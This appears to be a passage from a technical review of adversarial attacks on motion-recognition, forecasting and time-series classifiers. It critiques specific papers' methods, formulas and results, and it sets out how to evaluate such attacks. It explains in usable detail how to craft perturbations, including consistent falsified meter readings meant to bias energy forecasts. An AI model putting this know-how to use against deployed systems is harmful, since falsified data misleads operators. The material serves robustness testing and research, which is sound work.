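The manifold in these papers is a set of rules about single poses rather than a learned model. A motion is on the manifold if every pose has the right bone lengths and possible joint angles, so randomly reordering its frames would leave it there. Only the projection step takes time into account, by also matching the accelerations of the clean motion. The reported shares therefore include any motion made up of possible poses, even if a person couldn't perform it at that speed.

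In tests with 50 participants, 85% of the on-manifold motions still looked more natural than their off-manifold counterparts. In side-by-side comparisons with the original, viewers missed 94.63% of on-manifold changes and 84.69% of off-manifold ones. Since projection changes both the poses and the accelerations, the tests can't separate their effects.

### Fewer queries

In *Bones of Contention*, Cao, Ye and colleagues (2025) criticise BASAR for using queries on joints that barely affect the recogniser's output. Their attack, ISAAC-K, uses Grad-CAM on a surrogate model to select the most influential joints, then perturbs only those same joints in every frame. It adapts RayS, an image attack that considers only whether each coordinate moves up or down. For each pattern of directions, a binary search finds the smallest change that alters the label. Constraints on bone length and temporal consistency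 keep the motion plausible. Across ten recognisers and three datasets, ISAAC-K needed far fewer queries on average than BASAR.

The savings require more assumptions, since ISAAC-K needs a surrogate whose important joints match those of the target. BASAR's projection can also be used with other attacks. In the extended study, adding it to plain RayS on HDM05 raised the share of on-manifold examples from 27.2% to 56.7% against ST-GCN and from 60.8% to 94.0% against SGN.

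A second attack by Cao and colleagues, ISAAC-N, uses no queries. It replaces joints that are irrelevant to the action, for example by giving a person who is drinking water a different posture from the waist down. The changes are large, but they can preserve the true label, because someone who kneels while drinking is still drinking. A search for nearby natural motions may instead change the true label even though the motion stays close to the original.

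### One denoising step under two labels

A diffusion model removes noise in many small steps. Chang and colleagues use one that processes a whole motion clip and takes a class label, so it can restore the same noisy clip as different actions depending on the label. They argue that attacks look like noise because they optimise against a single clip and follow a classifier's gradient, which often points away from natural motion. Their attack takes its direction from the diffusion model instead, and needs only the predicted label from the recogniser.

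The attack picks a wrong class at random at the start. At each iteration, it picks a random noise level and adds noise to both the original motion and the current altered one:

xₜ₊₁ = √α·x₀ + √(1 − α)·ε

Here x₀ is the motion, ε is random noise and α is smaller at higher noise levels. The diffusion model then takes a single denoising step for each motion. It treats the original as a member of its true class and the altered motion as a member of the wrong class. The expected result of this step is

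μ = γx₀ + λε + δ·∇log p(xₜ₊₁, y)

where γ, λ and δ depend only on the noise level. The last term points towards motions that the model considers more likely for label y. Finally, the attack adds a noisy copy of the motion at level t, which is meant to keep the change from straying too far. The sum, κ = μ + xₜ, is the latent, the internal representation that the attack compares between the two motions. It then updates the altered motion:

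x_adv ← x_adv + (κ_adv − κ_src)

The effect is easiest to see in the first iteration, when the altered motion is still identical to the original. If both receive the same noise, all terms cancel except those that depend on the label. By Bayes' theorem, the difference is then

δ·[∇log p(y_adv | xₜ₊₁) − ∇log p(y_src | xₜ₊₁)]

Adding it makes the motion more typical of the wrong class and less typical of the right one, according to the diffusion model. A diffusion model conditioned on class labels therefore contains an implicit classifier. This classifier serves much the same purpose as a surrogate, and training it requires labelled motions, although Chang and colleagues emphasise that the attack needs no surrogate.

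The attack's loop, as printed in the paper, continues while the predicted label differs from the original one. If the recogniser is right at the start, the loop ends immediately, so the condition should presumably be reversed to continue while the label is still correct.

The second problem is the sign of the update. In the text, the attack minimises the distance between the two latents, which requires subtracting their difference, but the algorithm adds it. Suppose that in the first iteration, the denoising step returns 2.0 for one coordinate under the true label and 2.3 under the wrong one. Adding the difference moves the coordinate towards the wrong class, and subtracting it does the opposite. But from the second iteration on, the difference also includes how far the motion has already moved from the original. This part pushes the motion further from the original if added and pulls it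 back if subtracted.

Neither sign therefore does both things the paper describes: moving towards the wrong class and staying close to the original. With the printed sign, the distance term works against staying close. Chang and colleagues link to their code, and a tester should check the printed stopping condition and update against it before relying on them.

### Results on three datasets

Chang and colleagues attacked four recognisers, all defended by randomised smoothing, and the table gives averages over the four. FID again compares accelerations across whole groups of motions, and the naturalness score uses the fourth derivative of joint positions. Lower values are better for FID, naturalness and bone variation, but the scales differ between datasets.

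| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | FID | Naturalness | Bone variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100STYLE | I-FGSM | 79.21% | 165.98 | 169.3 | 15.11 |
| 100STYLE | SMART | 34.23% | 206.35 | 111.31 | 3.96 |
| 100STYLE | Diffusion | 100% | 19.62 | 16.39 | 3.06 |
| HDM05 | I-FGSM | 90.15% | 124.69 | 1,284.58 | 125.94 |
| HDM05 | SMART | 72.85% | 144.99 | 991.50 | 35.83 |
| HDM05 | Diffusion | 99.82% | 21.07 | 184.47 | 30.41 |
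| NTU60 | I-FGSM | 95.07% | 3.73 | 398.99 | 40.33 |
| NTU60 | SMART | 67.57% | 432.67 | 403.91 | 36.94 |
| NTU60 | Diffusion | 100% | 10.50 | 395.78 | 39.93 |

On the two motion capture datasets, the diffusion attack changed almost every label and produced much smoother motions than I-FGSM or SMART. The success rates are consistent with a test set of 279 clips per recogniser, which would mean that the attack failed on only two HDM05 clips, both against FR-Head. Against SkateFormer on 100STYLE, however, SMART and I-FGSM both caused less foot skating (the sliding of a foot that should be on the ground), and SMART kept bone lengths more constant.

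The diffusion attack's advantage in quality on clean motion capture disappeared on NTU60. Its FID was almost three times that of I-FGSM, its naturalness score was less than 1% better, and it varied bone lengths more than SMART did. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the Kinect recordings, which hides the noise that other attacks add. This is plausible, but the recording noise also limits the diffusion model, which learns the jitter in its training data as part of natural motion. They suggest training future models to separate movement from sensor noise.

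The comparison also favours the diffusion attack because randomised smoothing makes a model's gradients noisy, which affects I-FGSM and SMART but not an attack that uses only labels. When the gradient attacks averaged their gradients over several random draws, SMART's success rate against one 100STYLE recogniser rose from 42.65% to 81.00%, while I-FGSM's stayed at 81.72%. The quality gap remained, with an FID of 247.50 for SMART and 185.09 for I-FGSM, compared with 18.91 for the diffusion attack. A fairer test would also keep the size of the change to the motion the same across attacks.

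Against the same recogniser, the range of noise levels affected which flaws appeared. With only the lowest levels, where the model restores fine detail, FID fell to 14.01 but foot skating and bone variation increased. With only the highest levels, where the model determines the overall structure, bone variation fell to 1.62 but FID rose to 26.14.

A variational autoencoder, another type of generative model, gave an FID of 198.00 and more than 70 times the bone variation of the diffusion model. Chang and colleagues conclude that a single latent cannot represent motion well enough. They don't report how much the autoencoder distorts an unaltered motion when reconstructing it, so the attack may not have caused all of the distortion.

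The diffusion attack took 1.72 seconds per motion at 0.07 seconds per iteration, or about 25 iterations. If it checks the label after each iteration, it needs about 25 queries, while BASAR needs thousands. Most of the computation goes into training the diffusion model beforehand.

### When the new label may be right

The attack makes a motion more typical of another class. If it changes the motion enough, the action itself changes, and a recogniser that outputs the new action is correct. This risk is particularly high on 100STYLE, whose 100 classes are styles of movement, because one style can change gradually into another.

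The quality measures show whether a motion looks natural, not whether it is still the same action. An attack that replaced every clip with a real recording from another class would change nearly every label and score almost perfectly on FID, naturalness, foot skating and bone variation. Chang and colleagues deliberately avoid judging quality by distance from the original, so nothing in their results table would distinguish a subtle change from such a substitution.

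Chang and colleagues' most impressive result is also the most worrying, because the attack may have changed the action itself. In the transfer test on 100STYLE, the gradient attacks changed 42% to 65% of labels. The diffusion attack changed 97.49% on average, although it did not use the recogniser until it had finished. The four recognisers are built differently and may share a weakness, but the old labels may also no longer fit the motions. The average FID doubled to 39.76, so the motions also moved further from the clean data as a group. Chang and colleagues report how often the label changed, but not how often it changed to the class they had steered the motion towards. If the recognisers nearly always gave that class, a real change of action would be the simpler explanation.

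The FID scores in this experiment are also odd. They were about 20 for SkateFormer and FR-Head and about 60 for the other two recognisers, but an attack that ignores the recogniser should produce motions of the same quality whichever recogniser classifies them, apart from chance variation. Some part of the procedure must have differed, perhaps how each recogniser's data were prepared.

The version that stops as soon as the label changes is more likely to preserve the action, because it makes only the changes it needs. In one example that Chang and colleagues plot, it changed the accelerations less than SMART did. But the label could still first change at a point where people would also start to see another style.

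In the user study, volunteers saw batches of motions with the same label, some clean and some altered, and picked those they thought most likely to have been attacked. They picked the diffusion attack's motions less often than those of the other methods, which supports the claim that its changes are hard to notice. This is also weak evidence that the altered motions still show the labelled action, because a completely different action would stand out in the batch. However, nobody asked the participants which action or style they saw, and someone looking for tampering may accept a smooth, natural motion without noticing that its label no longer fits.

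*BASAR*'s viewer test shows that naturalness doesn't guarantee that the action is unchanged. Against SGN, viewers chose the recogniser's new label for about a third of the altered motions, although 60.52% of SGN's adversarial examples were on the manifold. *BASAR* notes that some of these examples look natural and could probably fool people when shown alone, but not next to the original.

Evidence from training is more favourable to BASAR. In the extended study, ST-GCN's accuracy on clean motions rose from 87.2% to 90.0% when on-manifold examples with their original labels were added to its training data, but fell to 85.5% when off-manifold examples were added. If most of the on-manifold examples had shown a different action, training on their original labels should have lowered accuracy. The test is indirect, though, and on MS-G3D the on-manifold examples did lower accuracy slightly, from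 94.4% to 93.6%. Repeating the experiment with the diffusion attack's motions would be informative, as would asking viewers to choose between the original label and the new one.

### Generators for other time series

For general time series, researchers have also trained networks to produce perturbations, but mostly to save time or to attack models that have no gradients. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses dynamic time warping and has no gradient. They first trained a student network to imitate the classifier's outputs. A second network, the generator, then took each series and the student's gradient as input and returned an altered series. Its loss combined the distance from the original with the student's output, and had no term relating one time step to the next. The attack found adversarial examples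 on all 42 UCR datasets they tested.

*GENADA* (August 2026) trains a generator G directly against a frozen classifier. During training, the perturbation is

δ = ε·tanh(G(x))

The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, so the perturbation stays within the budget and gradients can still pass through. Once trained, the generator produces a perturbation in a single pass, without the classifier's gradients. GENADA then replaces tanh with the sign function to use the full budget at every time step. The result has the same form as an FGSM perturbation and can have the same sawtooth. An iterative version applies the generator several times in smaller steps.

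The tests paired three two-class UCR datasets with three classifiers, giving nine combinations. GENADA changed 70.8% of labels on average and its iterative version 73.7%, compared with 79.9% for I-FGSM and 47.5% for FGSM. I-FGSM was the best of the four in six of the nine combinations, even though the comparison favours GENADA, because each of GENADA's figures is the best result from several generator designs. GENADA's largest win came on the electricity dataset PowerCons against a recurrent network, where I-FGSM changed only 11.3% of labels and FGSM 36.1%. I-FGSM was probably badly tuned in that test, since it did much worse than its own single-step version.

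Another variant learns from stored I-FGSM perturbations instead of from the classifier. It keeps tanh when producing perturbations, because I-FGSM's perturbations include intermediate values, which the sign function can't produce. On Strawberry, the largest of the three datasets, the best generators came close to I-FGSM or surpassed it. On GunPoint, which has only 50 training series, the weaker generators did much worse.

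GENADA is therefore useful when a tester has to attack many series quickly and can train a generator first. It does not search among natural series, because its generator learns only to fool the classifier. Its budget of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data is three to four times the 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used. In plotted examples, GENADA's perturbations were sometimes smoother than those of I-FGSM and sometimes easier to see. The paper suggests adding a critic to make the perturbations harder to see. To improve on CIASA's critic, it would have to evaluate whole stretches of a series, because a jump between two time steps can't be detected from either step alone.

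## Keeping perturbations consistent across overlapping forecast windows

A forecaster's input windows overlap, so an attack that perturbs each window separately can assign many different perturbations to the same reading (up to 96 with windows of 96 readings), but a meter reports only one value for each moment.

Most attacks on forecasters don't keep perturbations consistent across overlapping windows. *Fre-CW* traces most of the design ideas behind these attacks to image research, and the simplest attacks only replace the classification loss in FGSM, I-FGSM or PGD with the squared forecast error. Su and colleagues describe several attacks designed for forecasting. For example, ATSG uses the absolute error, and ADJM trains two classifiers to determine which windows to attack and whether to push their forecasts up or down. But these attacks still process one window at a time.

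*Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) considers a virtual power plant, a group of small energy sources that an operator manages as one. Falsified meter readings bias its forecasts and lead to wrong decisions on the electricity market. A false reading stays in the plant's record and affects every later forecast that uses it.

### One perturbation for each reading

Su and colleagues call perturbations temporally unified if every window that contains a reading vₜ gives it the same perturbation pₜ. The budget is relative, |pₜ| ≤ ε·|vₜ|, and applies to each variable separately. Their method, timestamp-wise gradient accumulation, adds up the gradients that the windows assign to each reading:

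gₜ = Σ ∂Lᵢ/∂vₜ, summed over all windows i that contain vₜ

Each iteration has four steps:

1. Cut all windows from the current, partly altered series and compute the raw gradient for each.
2. For each timestamp, add up the entries from all the windows that contain it.
3. Normalise these sums and add them to a running total over iterations, as in MI-FGSM.
4. Move each reading once, according to the sign of its total, and clip the result to the budget.

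By the chain rule, gₜ is the exact gradient of the total loss with respect to the shared series. The method is therefore essentially MI-FGSM applied to the whole series as one long input. A tester can implement it by storing one perturbation per timestamp, cutting the windows from the altered series, summing their losses and backpropagating the total to get gₜ. Each iteration takes one pass per window, the same as I-FGSM.

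Suppose three windows contain the same reading of 5, and their loss gradients with respect to it are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.2. The table shows how the linearised loss changes if the reading moves by 1%, or 0.05.

| Window | Gradient | Preferred direction | Loss if the reading rises | Loss if the reading falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Up | +0.020 | −0.020 |
| 2 | −0.1 | Down | −0.005 | +0.005 |
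| 3 | −0.2 | Down | −0.010 | +0.010 |
| Total | 0.1 | Up | +0.005 | −0.005 |

The sum of the gradients is positive, so the reading moves up and the total loss rises by 0.005. Using the perturbation from a randomly chosen window moves the reading down two times in three, which lowers the total loss by 0.0017 on average. A majority vote would always move it down. The attack has to add the gradients before taking the sign, because taking the sign discards their magnitudes, and the first window's gradient is larger than the other two combined.

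If each window could have its own version of the reading, the total loss would rise by 0.035, seven times as much as with the best shared change. Such conflicts are common in forecasting because the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the forecast minus the true value. If one window's forecast is too high and another's is too low, a change that raises both forecasts increases the first error and reduces the second.

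The update formula printed in the paper needs two corrections. First, it multiplies the sign by vₜ instead of |vₜ|, which moves negative readings in the wrong direction. This matters because the forecast errors the paper reports are typical of standardised data, where many values are negative. If the attack also worked on that scale, its 10% budget meant 10% of a reading's distance from the mean, not 10% of the meter's original value. Second, the formula uses the running total of gradients from before the current one is added. That total starts at zero, so the first iteration would change nothing. The group's code must differ here, since the paper reports a successful attack with a single iteration.

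### How much damage a consistent attack does

Su and colleagues tested attacks on three datasets: ETT (measurements from electricity transformers), electricity consumption and road traffic. They attacked four forecasters: FreTS, which is built from fully connected layers; SegRNN, a recurrent network; TimesNet, a convolutional network; and iTransformer, a transformer. The iterative attacks took ten steps of 1% of each value, just enough to use the whole budget. The table gives the rise in mean squared error when the attacker has full access to the model, averaged over the four forecasters.

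| Dataset | Clean error | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Summed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 0.408 | 6.3% | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Electricity | 0.204 | 7.5% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| Traffic | 0.570 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The electricity average depends heavily on iTransformer, whose error rose by 55.6%, while the other three models' errors rose by 15% to 24%. In a test with SegRNN on ETT, one iteration did almost as well as ten, so most of the gain there comes from adding up the gradients rather than from momentum or repetition.

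Su and colleagues used random selection to make the competing attacks consistent, which weakens those attacks in two ways. The chosen direction may be wrong for most of the total loss, as in the three-window example. Neighbouring readings also get their perturbations from different windows, which breaks up any pattern an attack had built across several time steps.

Another test on TimesNet and the traffic data shows how large the effect is. The middle column gives the rise in squared error when each window can have its own perturbations.

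| Attack | Windows attacked separately | One perturbation per reading |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 85.88% | 3.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 85.88% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.57% | 2.8% |
| ATSG | 103.66% | 3.2% |
| ADJM | 105.25% | 1.2% |
| Summed gradients | – | 15.5% |

Without the constraint, the ordinary attacks did five to seven times as much damage as the summed gradients, except for PGD, which did about four times as much. Random selection then removed more than 95% of their effect. The 15.5% is the best available estimate of what someone could achieve by altering the actual record, and testing windows separately would have greatly overstated it. The summed gradients transferred better to the other three models even when the competing attacks were unconstrained, but the average increases were tiny, at 0.87% compared with 0.17% for MI-FGSM.

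Some of the competing attacks may also have been poorly run. FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM have identical results on TimesNet and on all three transfer targets, which would require the gradients to keep practically the same signs through all ten iterations. PGD had too few steps for its random start, because a reading that starts at the lower edge of the budget and rises by a tenth of the budget in each of ten steps only gets back to its clean value.

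The reported clean error for SegRNN on the traffic data, 0.694, is also questionable. An attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which barely affected the other models, appeared to reduce it by 3.8%, to 0.668. The clean and attacked figures may come from slightly different evaluations. If the true clean error was close to 0.668, the summed gradients raised it by 8% instead of 4%.

Su and colleagues describe their perturbations as smoother than those of the other attacks, based on plots of a randomly selected input. The method has no smoothness term, but summing gradients across overlapping windows could have this effect. Away from the ends of the series, each reading occupies each of the 96 window positions exactly once. Any part of the gradient that depends only on window position therefore adds the same amount to the sum for each of these readings, so it can't produce a sawtooth pattern.

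### What the attacker would have to know

Su and colleagues justify their constraint by noting that a reading becomes part of a fixed record once the system has observed it. An attacker therefore has to choose each false reading before the later ones exist. But the summed gradient for a reading at time t includes a window that starts at t. This window contains readings up to t + 95, and its loss compares the 96-step forecast with true values up to t + 191. To compute this gradient with hourly data, the attacker would have to know almost eight days of future readings.

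Consistency and causality are therefore separate requirements. A consistent attack gives each moment a single value, while a causal attack chooses that value using only the information available at the time. The summed gradient is consistent but not causal. Developers can still use it to find the worst case for a recorded series, because they have the entire recording, but the results don't show what someone could do to a live meter.

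An attacker who uses only the newest window knows just one of the gradients in the sum. In the three-window example, that gradient gives the right direction only if the window with the gradient of 0.4 comes first. Even then, computing it requires true values that have not yet occurred.

Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, replaced those true values with the model's own forecast plus a little random noise, and estimated the latest traffic readings from earlier ones. The noise is meant to vary the attack's direction, but it also helps avoid the zero gradient that arises when an attack compares a forecast with itself. On data from 325 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, the attack altered 10% of the sensors and raised the mean absolute error from 1.98 to 6.13. With the true future values and a retrained model, the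 error rose from 2.03 to 6.47.

Not knowing the future therefore weakened this attack only slightly, but its perturbation budget was half of the entire range of speeds. On a Los Angeles dataset, the best version raised the error only from 6.35 to 7.94. Liu and colleagues report the Bay Area result as a degradation of 67.8% because they divide the increase by the error after the attack. The formula that Su and colleagues use would give 211%. The attack computes new perturbations for each window of 12 readings, so although it works without knowing the future, it doesn't resolve the contradictions between windows.

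Pushing all forecasts in the same direction would avoid some of these difficulties. The loss is then the forecast itself, so the attacker needs no true values. A change to a reading that raises the forecast in one window often raises it in others, so the gradients should conflict less and requiring consistency should weaken the attack less. Su and colleagues do not test their method with this goal.

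*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) also defines an attack as one signal added to the data stream, with the loss averaged over all windows. Its experiments, though, attack each window separately, at 50 points spread evenly over a year. The points are about 175 hours apart and each input covers 84 hours, so the windows don't overlap and their perturbations can't conflict. For the same reason, the experiments can't show how a false reading affects successive forecasts.

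### Attacks generated while data arrive

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, define attacks as causal, so the perturbation at time t may depend only on values observed up to t − d − 1, where d is the delay for computing and emitting it. Waiting lets an attacker observe more of the sequence but leaves less of it to change. They first run an ordinary attack on complete recordings, then train a recurrent network to predict each resulting perturbation from the data that precedes it. They applied this to spoken commands, where an attacker has to play the noise while the person is still talking.

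A tester could use the same approach to make the summed-gradient attack causal: compute the attack's perturbations on past data, using future readings, then train a network to imitate them from earlier readings alone. Comparing the damage from the two attacks on new data would show how much of it depends on knowing the future.

A live attacker may also have to decide when to act. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) treats this as an irrevocable choice at each time step, because the attacker cannot return to earlier data points. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, apply a similar idea to a convolutional network that forecasts household power use one step ahead from a limited buffer of recent data. A second model predicts a range for the next value, and INTARG attacks with FGSM, I-FGSM or a variant with momentum whenever this range is unusually wide compared with recent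 ones.

INTARG attacked fewer than 10% of time steps. With I-FGSM and a budget of 0.05 on data scaled from 0 to 1, the root mean squared error on one household's data was 0.280, compared with 0.129 for an attack that was not selective about time steps. Across all tests, the error was up to 2.42 times that of the unselective attack. However, Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues count the error only at the attacked steps, and their results tables don't give the error at those steps without an attack.

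A wide range normally indicates low confidence, although the INTARG paper describes it as a sign of high confidence and also notes that the range widens when demand is volatile. INTARG therefore probably selected moments at which the forecast was already poor. The effect of tripling the budget to 0.15 supports this, because the error of the selective attack rose only from 0.280 to 0.310, while the error of the unselective attack more than doubled, from 0.129 to 0.287. If the perturbations had caused most of the error at the selected steps, that error should have grown more.

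The paper also does not specify how the attack computes its gradient before the next true value is known, or whether a false reading stays in the buffer for later forecasts. A reimplementation should use a predicted value to compute the gradient and keep the false reading in the buffer. It should also measure the error at every step, since a perturbation can affect forecasts long after the attack has stopped.

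### A perturbed scan at CERN

Sliding-window classifiers have the same consistency problem. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, studied one at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles from the beam into an absorber. To align a crystal, operators rotate it while two monitors record beam losses. A convolutional network classifies each window of the recording as "channeling" (correctly aligned), "partial well" (a weaker effect at an unwanted angle) or "no channeling".

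Fink and colleagues define an adversarial sequence as a run of misclassified windows that agree on all the readings they share. After altering one window, an attack can therefore make further changes only to the newest reading in the next. The length of the run measures how long a wrong label could persist, and they regard a run of one window as spurious. To establish that a run cannot continue, one must prove that no permitted change to the newest reading would cause the next window to be misclassified. If a gradient attack fails to find such a change, this shows only that that particular attack cannot extend the run.

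Their experiment uses a simpler method, optimising one perturbation jointly over 16 successive windows of a recorded scan, much as Su and colleagues do with forecasts. The attack changed the labels in the targeted region from "channeling" to "partial well", an error that could make operators repeat a scan unnecessarily. The predicted probabilities changed smoothly from window to window, although the attack did not require this.

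The attack was demonstrated on one scan and had access to the whole recording, so it isn't causal either. Sixteen neighbouring windows with the same true label should also be much easier to attack together than forecast windows with different targets. The network averages its features over time, so moving the window by one reading should change its output very little. A harder test would make each altered reading final as the scan advances and count how many windows stay misclassified.

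The classifier also normalises each window by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Raising a reading by 0.1 therefore changes the network's input by about 0.1 in a window with a standard deviation of 1, but by only 0.05 in a window with a standard deviation of 2. A tester has to enforce consistency on the original readings and compute the gradient through the normalisation. If the perturbations were made identical in the normalised windows instead, the same reading would generally need a different value in each window.

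## Checking an attack's result and testing a defence with it

A changed output is evidence against a model only if the altered sequence keeps its original meaning and could have occurred in reality. It makes sense to check the meaning first, because a smooth, plausible motion that shows a different action is not an adversarial example. The remaining checks are whether the motion is physically plausible, how visible the change is, and whether any comparison with other attacks is fair, in that order.

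### Has the true label survived?

The size of a change doesn't show whether the original label is still correct. Cao and colleagues' ISAAC-N attack replaces joints that don't matter to the action, which is a large change but can leave the label correct. A small change can make the label wrong, for example by turning a short pulse into a long one. The most direct test is to ask viewers to choose between the original label and the recogniser's new one, as Wang and colleagues did for SMART.

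A test in which people label the attacked clips should also include clean clips, because people mislabel those too. Suppose viewers choose the original label for 95% of clean clips and for 76% of the clips that fooled the model. Since 76/95 is 0.8, roughly a fifth of the successful attacks changed the action itself. Excluding those would lower a success rate of 90% to about 72%.

Few people can name the class of an accelerometer trace by looking at it, so a tester can use the distances between classes to judge whether a perturbation may have changed the class. If the nearest clean series of another class is at a Euclidean distance d, a perturbation with a Euclidean norm below d/2 leaves the altered series closer to its original than to any recorded series of another class. Belkhouja and colleagues found WISDM series of different classes within a distance of 2, so for those series the norm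 must be below 1. With 100 values per series, this means a budget below 0.1 per value. A limit on dynamic time warping distance doesn't guarantee that the altered series stays closer to its original, because that distance doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Even with Euclidean distance, the rule only makes a change of class less likely.

For trajectories, the question is whether the altered past can still lead to the recorded future, which is why Schumann and colleagues constrained both.

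### Could the sequence have occurred?

Physical checks should use the final altered sequence, in its original units and at its original frame rate, and include the largest value as well as the average. Moving one frame of a 70-frame clip by 1 cm at 30 frames per second adds 18 m/s² of acceleration at that frame, but only about 0.5 m/s² on average.

Bone lengths need to be checked both between frames and against the clean recording. Chang and colleagues measure how much each bone's length varies between frames, but that measure would be zero for a forearm that is 5 cm too long throughout the clip. Such constant errors matter because Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto, in *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition*, attack recognisers by changing only bone lengths. Comparing each bone with the clean recording would reveal a constant error, but it would also count the correction of a tracking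 error as damage.

Preprocessing can make a check impossible. Chang and colleagues measure foot skating by comparing a foot's speed with its height above the ground. They left this check out for HDM05 because their preprocessing fixes the hip at the origin, so a planted foot appears to slide whenever the body moves forwards.

A quality score also needs to be compared with the score for unaltered data. In attacks on SkateFormer using 100STYLE, the foot-skating ratio was 0.047 for SMART and 0.079 for the diffusion attack. The results tables give no ratio for unaltered motions, so it is unclear which attack is closer to the ratio for real walking.

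### Would a person or a simple filter notice?

Every common measure has blind spots, and most also penalise some harmless changes:

| Measure | What it can miss | What it can wrongly penalise |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per coordinate | Jitter within the budget | A shift of the whole body |
| Average distance from the clean sequence | A jump in a single frame | The same movement a moment later |
| Acceleration or jerk | Slow drift, a changed posture | Jumps and footfalls |
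| Variation in bone length | A constant wrong length | Tracking errors in the recording |
| Foot skating | Errors in the upper body | Deliberate slides |
| FID | A changed action, a few bad clips | A different mix of actions |
| Power spectrum | Changes in the order of events | Natural but abrupt movements |
| Viewers' judgements of animations | Changes that only a filter detects | Jitter already in the recording |

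FID compares the averages and spreads of two groups of sequences. For a single feature it equals (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Suppose clean accelerations have a standard deviation of 1 and an attack adds independent, zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The combined standard deviation is 1.118, so FID is 0.014. If the recordings are noisier, with a standard deviation of 3, the same attack raises the standard deviation only to 3.041. FID is then 0.0017, about an eighth as large, because the recording noise masks the attack.

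This supports the explanation by Chang and colleagues that sensor noise hides adversarial noise on NTU60, but it doesn't explain SMART's FID there. SMART's FID was 432.67 and I-FGSM's was 3.73, yet their scores for the fourth derivative of position differed by only about 1%, and SMART varied bone lengths less. A disagreement this large is a reason to inspect the motions and check how the data were scaled. On 100STYLE, SMART came last of five attacks on FID but second on naturalness, foot skating and bone variation, so a paper that reported only one of these measures could rank it second or last.

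A power spectrum shows how much of a motion lies at each frequency. Chang and colleagues found that the motions from their diffusion attack had a spectrum close to that of real motions, while other attacks added energy at high frequencies. This is good evidence that the attack's motions are not jittery, but it doesn't establish that they unfold in a realistic order, because a clip played backwards has the same power spectrum as the original.

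Detectors need a false-alarm rate low enough to be useful when attacks are rare. Zhang and colleagues applied a threshold on acceleration variance to car trajectories, which caught 88% of the altered ones but also flagged 27% of the normal ones. If one trajectory in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 300 would be genuine.

Viewers should see animations, since Duan and colleagues noticed shaking that was not visible in still frames. It also helps to ask viewers separately which action a clip shows, whether it looks natural and whether someone has altered it. Chang and colleagues asked only the last question.

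### The fourth-derivative measure

Chang and colleagues argue that a comparison with the clean motion cannot show whether the altered motion looks natural in itself. They therefore propose a measure that needs only the altered motion:

naturalness = (1/T)·∫ J⁗(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Here J is the position of a joint, J⁗ is its fourth derivative and T is the length of the clip. The reasoning is that muscles produce force and force produces acceleration, so smooth muscle activity should keep the fourth derivative of position low.

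As printed, the formula has no absolute value or norm, so the integral collapses:

naturalness = (J‴(T) − J‴(0))/T

When the score averages signed fourth derivatives, it depends only on the jerk at the two ends of the clip. For the 30 cm reach in one second, the jerk is 18 m/s³ at both ends, so the score is zero. Shifting alternate frames by +1 cm and −1 cm at 30 frames per second adds a fourth derivative that switches between about +129,600 and −129,600 m/s⁴. These values nearly cancel in the average, so a violently shaking hand could score almost as well as a smooth one. If the score averages absolute values instead, the clean reach scores 54 and the shaking hand scores about 2,400 times as much.

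The published results almost certainly use magnitudes, because more than 70 scores, from 10.97 to 2,757.84, are all positive, and signed averages would often be negative. The paper doesn't specify whether the magnitude is an absolute value per coordinate, the length of a three-dimensional vector or a square, and it doesn't give the unit of time. Anyone who reimplements the measure should choose one version explicitly and reproduce a published score before comparing results.

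A version of the measure with a norm still has weaknesses. Doubling the frame rate multiplies the contribution of alternating jitter by 16, so scores from recordings at different rates are not comparable. A body frozen in mid-air scores zero, the best possible result, while a natural footfall scores badly because the force changes suddenly. Chang and colleagues describe the measure as aligned with human perception but do not report whether its scores correlate with viewers' judgements. Comparing the scores of altered motions with those of clean motions of the same action would be more informative than treating lower scores as always better.

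### Why success rates from different papers don't match

SMART's results show how much the set-up matters:

| | Benchmark of Diao and colleagues | Comparison by Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | NTU60 and NTU120, 60 frames per clip | 100STYLE, 23 joints |
| Recognisers attacked directly | ST-GCN, MS-G3D, CTR-GCN | Style classifier, STTFormer, SkateFormer, FR-Head |
| Defence | None | Randomised smoothing |
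| Iterations | 200 | 2,000 |
| Budget per coordinate | 0.01 | None reported |
| SMART's success rate | 93% to 100% | 29% to 43%, average 34% |

These figures don't show how much of the drop comes from the defence. The dataset alone makes a large difference, since SMART averaged 73% on HDM05 against the same four types of recogniser with the same defence.

The 34% success rate is also implausibly low. SMART had full access to the recognisers, but it succeeded in 42% of cases when Chang and colleagues made its examples on other models and transferred them. An attack with more information should do at least as well, so the direct attack was probably not using its information properly. Similar warning signs are a success rate that falls as the budget grows, or an iterative attack that succeeds less often than its single-step version. Random noise of the same size is a useful lower reference point.

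An attack's success rate can depend on how success is defined. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 clips correctly. An attack makes it misclassify 810 of those and changes its answers on 50 of the other 100, correcting ten. The success rate is 90% if it counts only clips the model originally classified correctly, and 86% if it counts changed answers across all clips. Accuracy falls by 80 percentage points.

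In work at CERN, Fink and colleagues measure the effect of preprocessing. After normalising each window, their pipeline adds zeros on the left until the input has 630 time steps. If an attack changes one value of the normalised window, the mean is no longer zero, and no signal from the beam-loss monitors could have produced that input. An attack may also alter the added zeros, which do not come from any monitor.

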